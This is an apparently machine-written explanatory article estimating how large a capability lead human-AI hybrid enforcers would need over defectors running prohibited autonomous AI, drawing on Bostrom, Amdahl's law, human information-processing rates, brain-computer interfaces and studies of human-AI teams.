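# How large a capability lead human-AI enforcers need over defectors who run autonomous AI

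## Hybrids, autonomous AI and why someone would have to police them

Artificial intelligence can be a tool for a person who still makes the decisions, or it can do a whole job by itself. Several writers on the long-run future think that software working alone may come to do most jobs faster and more cheaply than software working with a person. A society that wanted to keep people in charge might then ban autonomous AI. Someone would have to enforce the ban, and enforcers who obeyed it themselves would have worse tools than their opponents. They could still win if they had a large enough advantage in something else, most obviously computing power. The question is how large that advantage would need to be.

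The closest literature, on competition among many AI systems or many kinds of mind, is sparse. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk about worlds that might hold trillions of competing AI systems, calls the subject "still fairly underexplored" compared with the more familiar case in which one system ends up in control.

### The terms, and a case

A *hybrid* is a person and AI tools working as one system in which the person still makes some decisions. The link between them may be a screen or an implant. *Autonomous AI*, or pure AI, plans and acts with no human decisions along the way, even if a person set its goal and reads its reports at the end.

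A hypothetical trading firm uses software to read the news, forecast prices and draft trades, and an analyst chooses which trades go ahead. The firm is a hybrid, and the law requires it to stay one. The owners then change a setting so that the software approves its own drafts. Removing the human from a hybrid so that its AI parts run alone is called *unbundling*. The same software still runs on the same machines, so the owners did not have to invent or buy anything, and trades no longer wait for the analyst. The firm is now a *defector*, meaning any person, group, state or AI system that runs autonomous AI where the rules forbid it.

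The financial supervisor is the *enforcer*, a body of hybrids charged with finding and stopping defectors. Its investigators also use AI to sift trading records, but a person decides whom to investigate and when to freeze an account. Meanwhile, the firm earns more than its competitors and spends the profit on computing power, so the competitors must copy it or shrink. The supervisor may have trouble even detecting the offence, because an analyst who approves every draft unread makes no decisions under the definition but is still at the desk during an inspection.

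### Bostrom's argument about minds that outsource

The worry behind such a law is older than today's AI. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked it out for uploads, which are human minds running as software after a detailed brain scan. He asks what would follow if the outcome he describes were the default course of events, though he sees no strong reason for or against treating it as the default.

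Suppose engineers learn to isolate the faculties of an uploaded mind and connect them with faculties from other minds. Modules that conform to a common standard work together better and so earn more, which creates pressure to standardise. An upload can then rent the best arithmetic module on the market instead of keeping its own. It can do the same with language, and eventually with decisions about its own life, by hiring an executive module that scans its goals and manages its assets to suit. Some uploads will prefer to do these things for themselves. Bostrom compares them to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables. They enjoy it, but they are less efficient, and over time the uploads that outsource displace them. This could happen quickly, since uploads copy themselves almost instantly and the copies need no childhood. Their population could double in days.

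The end point might be a rich and intricate economy in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom regards that as the catastrophe, and he sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon. His argument therefore gives no reason to exclude a conscious machine successor whose welfare counts, but a rule that protects human decisions would still exclude it. The mechanism also applies to hybrids, since the trading firm's analyst performs a function that the firm keeps in-house even though a module would do it more cheaply.

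The argument's weakest assumption is that separate modules would outperform whole minds. Mathematics, language and executive modules might have to fit together so closely that the most efficient package is about the size of a human mind. Bostrom concedes this possibility and replies only that nobody has good grounds for confidence in it, since human-type minds may be optimal only under the constraints of human neurology. He is also unpersuaded that play, art and consciousness would survive as costly signals of quality, as a peacock's tail does, because minds that can let an auditor inspect them have an easier way to prove their worth.

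If the conditional holds, a society could try to stop the outsourcing type from arising at all, which Bostrom calls a non-starter as a main policy. Error-correcting codes and repeated checks could make copies practically perfect, but new types also come from combinations of modules whose effects nobody foresaw, from enhancement, from ordinary growth and learning, and from new ideas. To stop all of this, a society would have to ban individual experiment and social reorganisation and become, in his word, "fossilized". Even then the policy would fail if the starting population already included people with the wrong inclinations. He thinks ours surely does, because some people alive today would upload, copy themselves and give up leisure if it brought them an advantage, and he sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear. Laws against particular dangerous systems can help where the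 harm is clear and little would be lost, but only as a supplement.

The remaining option is to change the incentives. The simplest way is to ban outsourcing, but Bostrom thinks this is crude because outsourcing is, by assumption, the most efficient way to do many tasks, and a ban gives up all that output. He would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise the minds that keep their faculties. Outsourcing would then continue where it brings the greatest returns, and the authorities would set the tax high enough for the subsidised minds to go on thriving. Many outsourcers would be harmless or useful neighbours, as other species are to people now, and only those that threaten to take over the subsidised minds' niche would need restraint.

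The equivalent for the trading firm would be a tax on every trade that no person chose. The firm could evade this tax the same way it would evade the ban, by running its software alone while reporting an analyst at the desk. The tax is the cheaper policy and leaves fewer people with a reason to cheat, but someone still has to collect it and catch those who evade it.

Bostrom considers leaving the matter to the market, since people who value such minds could pay for their upkeep. He doubts this would work, because immensely powerful outsourcers might rob the others outright or bend legislation in their favour, and the original population's values might drift. The survival of the protected type is also a public good, so each person has a reason to wait for someone else to fund it.

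A single country could not sustain the policy for long, because taxing its most productive activity would make it fall behind rivals that do not. Selection would then resume between countries instead of within them. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it could maintain an inefficient policy indefinitely, though it would still have to prevent challenges from inside. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a moral code that provides for its own enforcement. He warns that it could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

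Bostrom's list of possible singletons includes a benevolent superintelligent machine, so his argument does not require the power at the top to be human or to include humans. The enforcers' difficulty arises because they must also live under the rule they enforce, a condition Bostrom does not impose.

### Why merging with machines may only postpone the contest

An obvious reply is that people might close the gap before any contest begins, by merging with their tools or becoming software themselves.

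Bostrom took up a version of this in his later book *Superintelligence*, where he discusses whole brain emulation, the technology behind uploads. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes for readers of the book, divides emulation into three steps: scanning a brain in sufficient detail, turning the scans into a model, and running the model on enough hardware. If emulation arrives before AI built from scratch, a *second transition*, from emulations to AI, may follow. One reason, from the outsourcing argument, is that an emulation inherits the brain's architecture, and a designer free of it may find something better.

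*Superintelligence 27*, from the same series of notes, gives Bostrom's reasons why the second transition, from emulations to AI, could be gentler. Emulations would already be numerous and fast when the new AI appeared, so the jump would be smaller relative to them. Control is probably easier when the controller and the controlled are close in cognitive ability, and a group that led in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AI undisturbed. People with enhanced minds would share some of these advantages. But society would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. On this summary, emulation probably lowers the risk of the first, but its effect on the total risk is unclear. Research on emulation might also teach AI builders enough about the brain to build AI before emulations exist, so emulations would have no head start.

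*Cyborg Periods* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) describes this sequence one domain at a time. In a *human period*, people clearly outperform AI systems, which are at most a little helpful. In a *cyborg period*, the two are comparably powerful but have different strengths, so teams of people and AI beat either alone. In an *AI period*, AI systems outperform people and do about as well as the teams, because the human contribution is negligible or negative. In 2023, the paper placed high-level organisational decisions in the human period, programming and trading in the cyborg period, and chess in the AI period. Domains move between periods at different times. Some may never reach an AI period, and others may pass through the cyborg period briefly or skip it.

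A commenter under the post proposes distinguishing a cyborg period from an AI period by asking how best to divide a $1,000 project budget between human labour and AI. In a cyborg period, neither share would fall to zero even if its price changed tenfold. In an AI period, the best division gives everything to AI, and moving even one dollar to a person makes the result worse. The commenter argues that this can happen even though a person can always defer to the machine. If the person's advice is much worse in, say, 99.9 per cent of cases, the system has to recognise the other 0.1 per cent to benefit from it, and it may have no reliable way of doing so.

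During a cyborg period, human-AI hybrids are stronger than autonomous AI, so defecting from a prohibition on autonomous AI brings no advantage and the rule takes almost no effort to enforce. The rule starts to constrain people in the AI period, when its enforcers have lost that superiority. Because policing draws on several domains at once, including cybersecurity, investigation and persuasion, the enforcers would probably lose their superiority one domain at a time.

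McConaghy welcomes the merger of people with AI in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an undated set of slides. On his figures, a silicon "co-brain" would have at least a hundred times the storage and computing power of the biological one, but the narrow link between the two limits its use. He argues that as the link widens, the silicon will do more of the computing, until it does far more than the biological brain. Market demand and fear of AI will then move people from a "bio+silicon stack" to a "pure silicon stack", though he maintains that they will still be the same people. He gives no data for this progression and doesn't rule out a stable mixture. His view is of interest mainly because he wants people to keep a role in the future and recommends merging as the way to do it, yet still treats the hybrid as a temporary stage. He also expects that if Western governments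 do not permit the more invasive implants, ambitious smaller nations will go first. The same reasoning would apply to a ban on autonomous AI.

### The case against inevitability

Guive Assadi, of the Center for the Governance of AI, treats the outcome as open. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, he defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, supported larger populations, and tended to win fights over land, but early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. No one could have weighed these effects on behalf of humanity, because global coordination was impossible with Stone Age technology.

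Modern history, however, offers some evidence that uncompetitive practices can last for decades. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and relaxing the rules would probably make those countries more competitive. Assadi doubts that such practices will always survive. People today live far above subsistence and can tolerate inefficiency, but that may change if growth reaches a limit and population catches up. Technology also changes too fast now for selection to eliminate institutions that fit it badly, and a long stagnation would give selection time to do so.

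He identifies conditions that could stop competitive pressure. A *world government* might ban practices that bring military or economic advantage. *Strong multilateral coordination* might do the same without a central power: the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited their own licences, rotated the fishing spots by lot and policed the scheme themselves. A *strong defensive advantage* would let a community ignore its competitors, as the Andaman islanders could until ships were able to reach them. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all of these are absent, its probability has a lower bound:

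P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no values. With 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, chosen here only to show the arithmetic, the bound is about 0.5. The formula ignores the chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first. It shows that someone who dismisses the danger must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. It sets no upper limit, because a condition can hold and still not be enough. Assadi notes that a world government, for example, would make an evolutionary future avoidable but would not necessarily prevent it.

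Hybrids would still need to win contests under any of these conditions. World government and multilateral coordination both work by restraining people who would gain from defecting, so both need enforcers. In Assadi's account, the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot use force against states that it judges to be building nuclear weapons, so it has to rely on such means as withholding aid. Strong defences would protect a society of hybrids from conquest, but a defector behind equally strong defences would be just as hard to reach. Assadi's most hopeful technological prospect suits hybrids least, because it relies on autonomous AI for enforcement. Advanced AI systems do not age, and their developers could reset them if their goals drifted, so they might hold a civilisation to its chosen values while doing most of its work and enforcing its laws.

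### The enforcers' inequality

A society forbids autonomous AI because hybrids would lose to it in open competition. Hybrid enforcers also have to compete with it, because they must find a hidden system, get access to it, and act before it moves or copies itself. The weakness that makes the rule necessary therefore also makes it harder to enforce. Enforcement may still be possible, because a less efficient side can win if it is sufficiently larger.

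A simple piece of accounting keeps the quantities apart. It was made for this reference, it comes from no published estimate, and the numbers that go with it are invented. Let the *resource lead*, R, be the enforcers' effective compute divided by the defectors', where *effective compute* means computing hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Twice the chips running software half as efficient is no lead at all. Let the *human handicap*, H, be how many times less a hybrid achieves than autonomous AI with the same resources. Dividing one by the other gives the *capability margin*, R/H, which is the lead the enforcers have left after paying for the humans in their systems. The *required ratio*, M, is how many times more effective force they need in order to win with a stated probability. They can expect to win, with that probability, when

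R/H ≥ M

Suppose the supervisor has 20 times the effective compute of the trading firm, but keeping investigators in the loop makes its systems 4 times less effective. Its capability margin is then 20/4, or 5. That is enough if the supervisor needs a threefold advantage, but if it needs a tenfold one, it must either double its compute or halve the handicap, either of which would raise the margin to 10.

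H is below 1 wherever the human helps, and this helps the enforcers in Kulveit and Hadshar's human and cyborg periods. In the AI period, they rate AI systems and human-AI teams about equal, so H should be near 1 if the person can defer to the machine. If the law requires a real human decision, the person can't defer, and H can rise well above 1 because that decision adds delay as well as errors.

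M is harder to estimate. Bostrom gives no figure for it, and Assadi finds it unclear how large an economic disparity conquest would require. He points out that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul. Against an opponent with a threat like that, M is large. If only one side learned to block nuclear missiles, a modest lead might be enough for that side. M therefore depends heavily on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend in a given kind of conflict, and on the probability of success that the enforcers require.

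The *response time*, T, runs from the start of a defection to the moment the enforcers stop it. It matters because R changes over time. If the trading firm doubles its effective compute every month while the supervisor's stays the same, R falls from 5 to 2.5 after one month and to 1.25 after two. If M is 3, the supervisor has about three weeks before R falls below it.

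## How much a human in the loop slows an AI system

Human involvement handicaps an AI system partly by slowing it down. A person may need minutes for a judgement that software makes in a fraction of a second, and the software often can't continue until the person answers. The size of the slowdown depends on how much of the work the person does and how fast the machine does the rest. To isolate the effect of time, we assume here that the person decides exactly as well as the software would.

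### Amdahl's law and the speed handicap

Computer engineers have a formula for this. Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967, gives the overall gain from speeding up only part of a job. Take a job that costs an unaided person one unit of time. If a share h of it stays human and AI does the rest s times faster, the human part still takes h and the machine part takes (1 − h)/s. The whole job therefore gets faster by

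speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Under Amdahl's law, if human work takes up a fraction h of the original time, a faster machine can speed up the whole job by a factor of at most 1/h. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the law to AI tools for hardware design. In its example, producing a candidate design takes 20 per cent of the total time. A tool that does this part 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster, and an infinitely fast tool would make it only 1.25 times faster.

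Autonomous AI has no human part, so it does the whole job s times faster. Dividing s by the hybrid's speed-up gives the speed part of H, which simplifies to

H = 1 + h(s − 1)

The table applies this to an AI that works 1,000 times faster than a person, except in the last column, where the AI works 10,000 times faster. The values of h and s are illustrative.

| Share left to the person (h) | Hybrid's speed-up (s = 1,000) | H (s = 1,000) | H (s = 10,000) |
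|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 101 | 1,001 |
| 1% | 91 | 11 | 101 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 2 | 11 |

A firm that has automated 99 per cent of its work is still eleven times slower than a competitor that has automated all of it. The last column shows that the handicap grows as AI improves. To keep H at 11 when the machines become ten times faster, the enforcers would have to automate nine-tenths of the work their people still do.

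The running example uses the middle row, where H = 11. At that value, the financial supervisor's twentyfold lead over the trading firm gives it a capability margin of 20/11, or about 1.8, down from 5. For a threefold advantage, the supervisor would now need 33 times the firm's compute.

Even this may be too favourable to the supervisor, because dividing R by H treats compute as a substitute for time, and extra compute hardly speeds up the supervisor's work on a single case. Suppose the supervisor could turn its whole twentyfold lead into machine speed, so that its AI worked 20,000 times faster than a person. Its speed-up on one case would rise from 91 to 99.5, while the firm's autonomous system would still have a speed-up of 1,000. R/H is a fair measure where the enforcers can spread their compute over many cases and have people for all of them.

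### What determines the human share

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as a long series of small decisions. A fraction of them are novel, meaning the software cannot reliably predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check the output and correct mistakes, so human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better software reduces the effort per decision, but total human effort still grows in proportion to task size.

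Reliability is one reason a human in the loop slows an AI system. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 36.6 per cent of the time. Under Liang's formula, keeping each stretch of work at least 80 per cent reliable requires a human check every 22 steps. If the agent is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the interval grows to 223 steps. Human checking can therefore become a very small part of the work, but it still grows in proportion to the length of the task. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality largely follows from the assumptions. It also weakens where a machine can check the result, as with code that has tests or a mathematical proof.

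Liang's model covers only mental effort, and Liang notes that laboratory experiments, shipping and installing hardware take time however capable the software is. These delays slow both sides, which reduces the handicap, H. If such waiting makes up 1 per cent of the original job and the person does another 1 per cent, H falls from 11 to about 1.9. An elevenfold handicap is therefore plausible only in contests that take place almost entirely in software.

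*Leverage Laws* (Loosmore, 2026) divides the person's time into planning the task, answering the agent's questions and reviewing the result. In this theory, the time spent on questions and reviews can shrink towards zero as the agent accumulates shared context and automated checks take over. Planning time cannot, because every task contains something new and people can only express it so fast. However, an instruction reused for 1,000 runs adds only a thousandth of its planning time to each, so a supervisor might write one rule for freezing accounts and let software apply it to thousands of cases. Loosmore adds that such instructions need upkeep when conditions change. Defectors have a strong incentive to change those conditions, since each new way of hiding makes the old rule less useful. Software that applies one rule for months without a person looking at individual cases is also close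 to autonomous AI.

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) responds to the objection that humans are a bottleneck by proposing that they step in only at critical decision points. It argues that a short delay is acceptable if it raises the chance of success enough, and that the best amount of human involvement will probably decline as AI improves. The paper acknowledges that delay is a real problem in time-critical work. Stopping an AI system that may copy itself elsewhere is time-critical.

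### Waiting time and volume

*Latency* is how long one decision takes, and *throughput* is how many decisions are made in a given period. An enforcement body can increase throughput by hiring more people.

Suppose an enforcer runs 1,000 AI agents that each make 60 decisions an hour. The agents refer 1 per cent of these to a person, who spends five minutes reviewing each one, and they go on with other cases while they wait. Together they make 60,000 decisions and 600 referrals an hour. Reviewing those referrals takes 3,000 minutes, enough to keep 50 people busy for the full hour. Round-the-clock cover takes 210 people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sickness. Having 50 reviewers on duty is a bare minimum, because with no slack they can never clear a backlog left by a busy hour.

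If a person would need five minutes for each decision and these agents take one minute, they are only five times faster, and H is 1.04. An agent from the running example would decide in 0.3 seconds. A thousand of those would produce 120,000 referrals an hour and need 10,000 reviewers. The number of reviewers per agent is h × s, which is almost exactly H − 1, so at H = 11 it takes about ten people to keep one agent fully occupied.

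With all ten reviewers working, the agent loses no output. But each referred case still waits five minutes, during which an autonomous agent of the same speed could make 1,000 decisions. Additional reviewers can handle more cases at once, but they can't speed up the review of any one case.

More AI copies do not help with this either. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports how long language model teams of different sizes took to complete work divided among them in advance. Tasks that split into independent pieces gained most from extra agents, while tasks whose steps depended heavily on one another gained almost nothing. Even the most divisible tasks sped up much less than Amdahl's law would allow. Defectors face this limit too, so they cannot speed up at will by adding machines, but they avoid the added human delay.

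Human latency does not delay a job when it falls outside the *critical path*, the chain of steps that determines when the whole job ends. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that real workflows are not a single line of steps, and that their duration depends on the critical path, competition for resources and when people are available. The supervisor's software could keep tracing payments while an investigator decides whether to freeze an account. But the freeze has to wait for that decision, which takes hours instead of minutes if the referral arrives at night when nobody is on duty.

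### When reviewers cannot keep up

Suppose the body with the slower agents has only 25 reviewers, who spend five minutes on each case. They can handle 300 cases an hour, but 600 arrive. After eight hours, 2,400 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait eight hours. The reviewers can prevent this backlog by spending two and a half minutes on each case. If the agents then become ten times faster and refer 6,000 cases an hour, the reviewers can keep up only by spending 15 seconds on each.

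Nobody can read a case file in 15 seconds, and the easiest way to clear the queue is to approve everything. The records then look good because they show a human approval for every case and almost no delay. But a person who approves cases unread makes no decisions, so the hybrid has become autonomous AI without anyone deciding to unbundle it. The mistakes are also likely to be serious, because agents refer the cases they are least certain about. A defector who understood the queue could cause this deliberately by producing thousands of harmless transactions that look suspicious.

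The enforcement body could rule that a case without a proper review counts as refused. Every approval would then still involve a real human decision, but the backlog would return, to the benefit of suspects. The body could also have reviewers read a random tenth of the referrals carefully. That would show how often the agents are wrong, but the other 90% would go through on the software's judgement alone.

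### Buterin's case for merging

If people are the slow part, one remedy is to speed them up. A *brain-computer interface* carries signals between the brain and a machine without relying on ordinary speech or movement. An *exocortex* would be a computer linked so closely to the brain that it worked as an extra part of it.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, argued in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* for much closer cooperation between people and computers, beginning with brain-computer interfaces. He wrote that unless a world government can find and stop every small group with some computer hardware, someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, and no combination of people using tools with their hands could compete with it. In his view, brain-computer interfaces would shorten the two-way loop between person and machine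 from seconds to milliseconds and reduce the mental effort of getting a computer to gather facts, make suggestions or carry out a plan. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin about the essay for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said he suspected merging with AI was a vain hope.

Transmission could plausibly take milliseconds, but the loop also includes the time the person needs to understand a question and decide on an answer. Suppose clicking and typing take 10 seconds of a 300-second review. A perfect interface would remove those 10 seconds and lower H from 11 to about 10.7. If the implant instead made the person think ten times faster, H would fall to about 2. Faster input and output would help a great deal with tasks like steering a cursor, where decisions are small and frequent, but enforcement decisions consist mostly of reading and thinking.

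### How fast people think

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews measurements from most of a century and estimates that human behaviour has a throughput of about 10 bits a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The paper's simplest example is an advanced typist who produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable.

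People take in information for a task at a similar rate, so slow fingers do not explain the result. In a contest to solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, one record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds before covering his eyes. The arrangement of a cube amounts to about 65 bits, so he absorbed roughly 12 bits a second. The senses collect around a billion bits a second. Conscious thought also appears to be strictly serial. Even chess grandmasters, for example, consider possible moves one at a time. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Elon Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second through an implant from his company Neuralink, and that a telephone would be enough for that rate.

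Estimates of how fast people process information are rough and depend on what is counted. Zheng and Meister's table runs from 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and as much as 50 for recognising objects. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) estimates speech at 39 bits a second when counted by sounds and about 13 when counted by words. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, consider such estimates accurate only to about an order of magnitude. They also give an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction. At that speed, a reviewer with five minutes can read about 1,200 words of evidence, with no time left to think about it.

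Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Deciding whether to freeze someone's account is a conscious task, so counting the unconscious signals would do little to show that enforcers can decide faster.

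A gap in the measurements leaves more room for hope. Jiang (2026) observes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that they all come from people acting through an ordinary body on a fixed task, so a faster internal stream of plans could exist without showing up in them. Jiang doubts that it would be orders of magnitude faster, because the brain's timing evolved to control a body. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that neural engineering may never bypass the speed limit on conscious thought, though he could not say why the limit exists.

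### What interfaces can add

Current brain-computer interfaces are no faster than ordinary communication. Zheng and Meister cite a 2021 implant that decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and a 2023 implant that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half the typist's rate. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle claims that implants inside the cortex now match average typing and texting speeds, though he has a commercial interest in the comparison because he works for Paradromics, which makes such implants.

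Devices that need no surgery were slower in 2026. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that users achieved 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second with the Brainfingers device, compared with roughly 5 to 6 with a mouse. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* analyses a system that flashes a grid of 36 characters and detects the brain's response to the one the user wants. Each selection takes at least 1.5 seconds, and more realistically 3, because the brain needs time to respond. Even with perfect accuracy, the user can convey only about 1.7 to 3.4 bits a second.

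Recording from more of the brain should improve these rates, but it would not make a reviewer decide faster. Angle gives a good reason for wanting detailed recordings even if decisions are slow, comparing them to a speed camera, which needs many pixels to capture a number plate of only a few characters. He accepts a rate of 10 to 50 bits a second for decisions and argues that people want rich interfaces for other reasons, such as seeing again or moving a robotic arm as their own.

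Jiang explains why the gains would level off. A better implant produces a cleaner signal and shortens the path from intention to action. But a machine can also decode brain activity that doesn't reflect a decision. The person may be reading a word or have just rejected it, and may cancel an action after preparing it. Someone still has to select and confirm what the machine has read, and as the hardware improves, confirmation increasingly limits the system's speed. An implant could avoid this delay by predicting that the investigator will approve and acting before they do, but then the software would be making the decision that the law reserves for the investigator.

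Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, models a similar idea. The paper compares implants with *brain organoids*, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells that surgeons might one day add to a person's brain. An implant can connect the brain to unlimited computing power, but Kitamura assumes that any processing that makes consent valid must happen in the brain, and that the brain can exchange information with the machine only as fast as its own capacity allows. This limits how much a person can authentically consent to per second, however powerful the machine is. AI capability grows exponentially in the model, so it eventually exceeds what implants alone can offer, and people then need organoids, alone or with implants.

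The ceiling on implants follows from Kitamura's assumption about consent, and no data support it. It still fairly describes the enforcers' position, because their law also requires the decision to be the person's own. The claim that organoids would remove the ceiling is much weaker, because more tissue might not speed up decisions. The brain already has tens of billions of neurons and, on Zheng and Meister's estimate, still delivers only about 10 bits a second.

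Buterin treats interfaces as only a first step. He expects that biology will later improve the brain directly, and that people may upload their minds to computers. Those steps could speed up thought as well as communication. If an upload thought 1,000 times faster than a person does now, the speed part of H in the running example would be 1, and human decisions would no longer slow the enforcers down. Bostrom's outsourcing problem would remain, because it applies to fast uploads too.

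## Whether human-AI teams still beat AI alone

Delay is only part of the human handicap. A slow team can still come out ahead if the person improves its decisions enough, and it falls further behind if the person makes them worse. If we count output in correct decisions per hour, the two effects multiply:

H = speed part × (accuracy of AI alone / accuracy of the team)

The speed part comes from Amdahl's law and is never below 1 if the machine is at least as fast as the person. H therefore falls below 1 only where the accuracy the person adds outweighs the delay.

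### Why adding a person can make the result worse

Adding a person to an AI system can lower the quality of its work. The person could avoid this by accepting every suggestion the AI makes, but then they would add nothing. To improve the work, they have to override the AI, and they will sometimes do so when it was right.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measure how often each side could correct the other. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right alone, b the share where the AI is wrong and the person is right, and w the share where the AI is right and the person is wrong. Suppose the person overrides the AI in a fraction p of the cases where they know better, and in a fraction q of the cases where they know worse. Then

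team accuracy = a + pb − qw

and the team beats the AI only if p/q is greater than w/b. If a person and an AI disagree 1,000 times and the person is right once, w/b is 999. The person would have to be more than 999 times as likely to override the AI in that one case as in any of the others. Hardly anyone knows their own mistakes that well.

The $1,000 budget test from the discussion of *Cyborg Periods* applies the same idea to spending. In an AI period, moving a dollar from AI to a person makes the project worse, either because it would have bought useful computing or because the person's input adds errors. The test's proposer suggests tracking real budgets, such as the share of quantitative trading costs that goes to expert analysts. For the trading firm in the running example, that share would show how much the owners gain by unbundling.

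The budget test is harder for people to pass than getting H below 1. H compares a hybrid with autonomous AI that has the same computing resources, so a person who improves the result slightly without adding time brings H just below 1. That person still fails the budget test if spending their salary on computing would have improved the result more.

### Centaurs in chess

Chess has the longest record of people and machines competing as teams. In freestyle chess, players can use any computers they like during a game. Players call a person working with a chess program, or engine, a *centaur*. The largest freestyle series, sponsored by the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, had eight events between 2005 and 2008, according to *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*.

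ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that about 50 teams from twenty countries entered the qualifier for the 2005 PAL/CSS Freestyle chess tournament. Grandmasters and prominent computer teams joined in the next round. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two Hydra machines, running on special chess hardware with 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated before the quarter-finals. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won on 19 June, playing as ZackS. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, far below grandmaster level, and notes that they used three computers for analysis. Their chess skill can hardly explain the win, so their advantage probably came from how they used the computers. One short tournament is thin evidence,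 but it suggests that in 2005 even weak players could add something to an engine.

In a later freestyle tournament, an entrant called Mission Control ran an engine alone on powerful hardware and did so well that spectators wondered whether it would become the first engine-only champion. One of its opponents wrote, in ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, that he could not tell during their game whether he was facing an engine or a centaur. Enforcers would have the same trouble with a defector who has taken the human out of a human-AI team, since they may not be able to tell from the defector's actions alone whether a person chose them.

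The dispute over whether people still contribute has since moved to correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation does not forbid computers. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* denies that the engine does all the work, because players and engines research openings together. In the comments on *Cyborg Periods*, one person cites a forum answer that centaurs still beat engines. Another argues that a centaur cannot be weaker than its engine because the human can always play the engine's move. In a reply, a commenter objects that the forum answer rests on a 2016 interview, and that engine ratings come from tournaments with limited hardware and so are not easy to compare with centaurs' results. The same commenter guesses that $1 million of extra computing would now improve play more than the best human partner does.

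Both sides could be right, because a skilled human partner might still improve an engine slightly on equal hardware and yet be a poor use of money. Chess is also becoming a bad test of the question, since the strongest players now mostly draw, with or without human help.

### What experiments found

Most enforcement work looks nothing like chess. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) gives a broader view by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses 370 results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

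Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Compared with the better of the two, teams did worse at choosing from a fixed set of options (−0.27) and better at creating something, such as a text or an image (0.19). With only 34 results, that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

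Results differed most by whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the team beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI (−0.54). One experiment used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 per cent, people 55 and the team 69. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI scored 73, people 81 and the team 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, which means their p/q, in the terms used above, is higher.

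The relevant figure for the enforcers is −0.54, which covers the cases where AI alone outperformed humans alone. Those are the cases where a ban on autonomous AI is hard to enforce, and in them the figure compares the team with AI alone, as H does. The overall average of −0.23 compares the team with whichever member is better. The negative sign means that adding people made those systems perform worse, but g is measured in standard deviations, so it doesn't give the factor by which performance fell.

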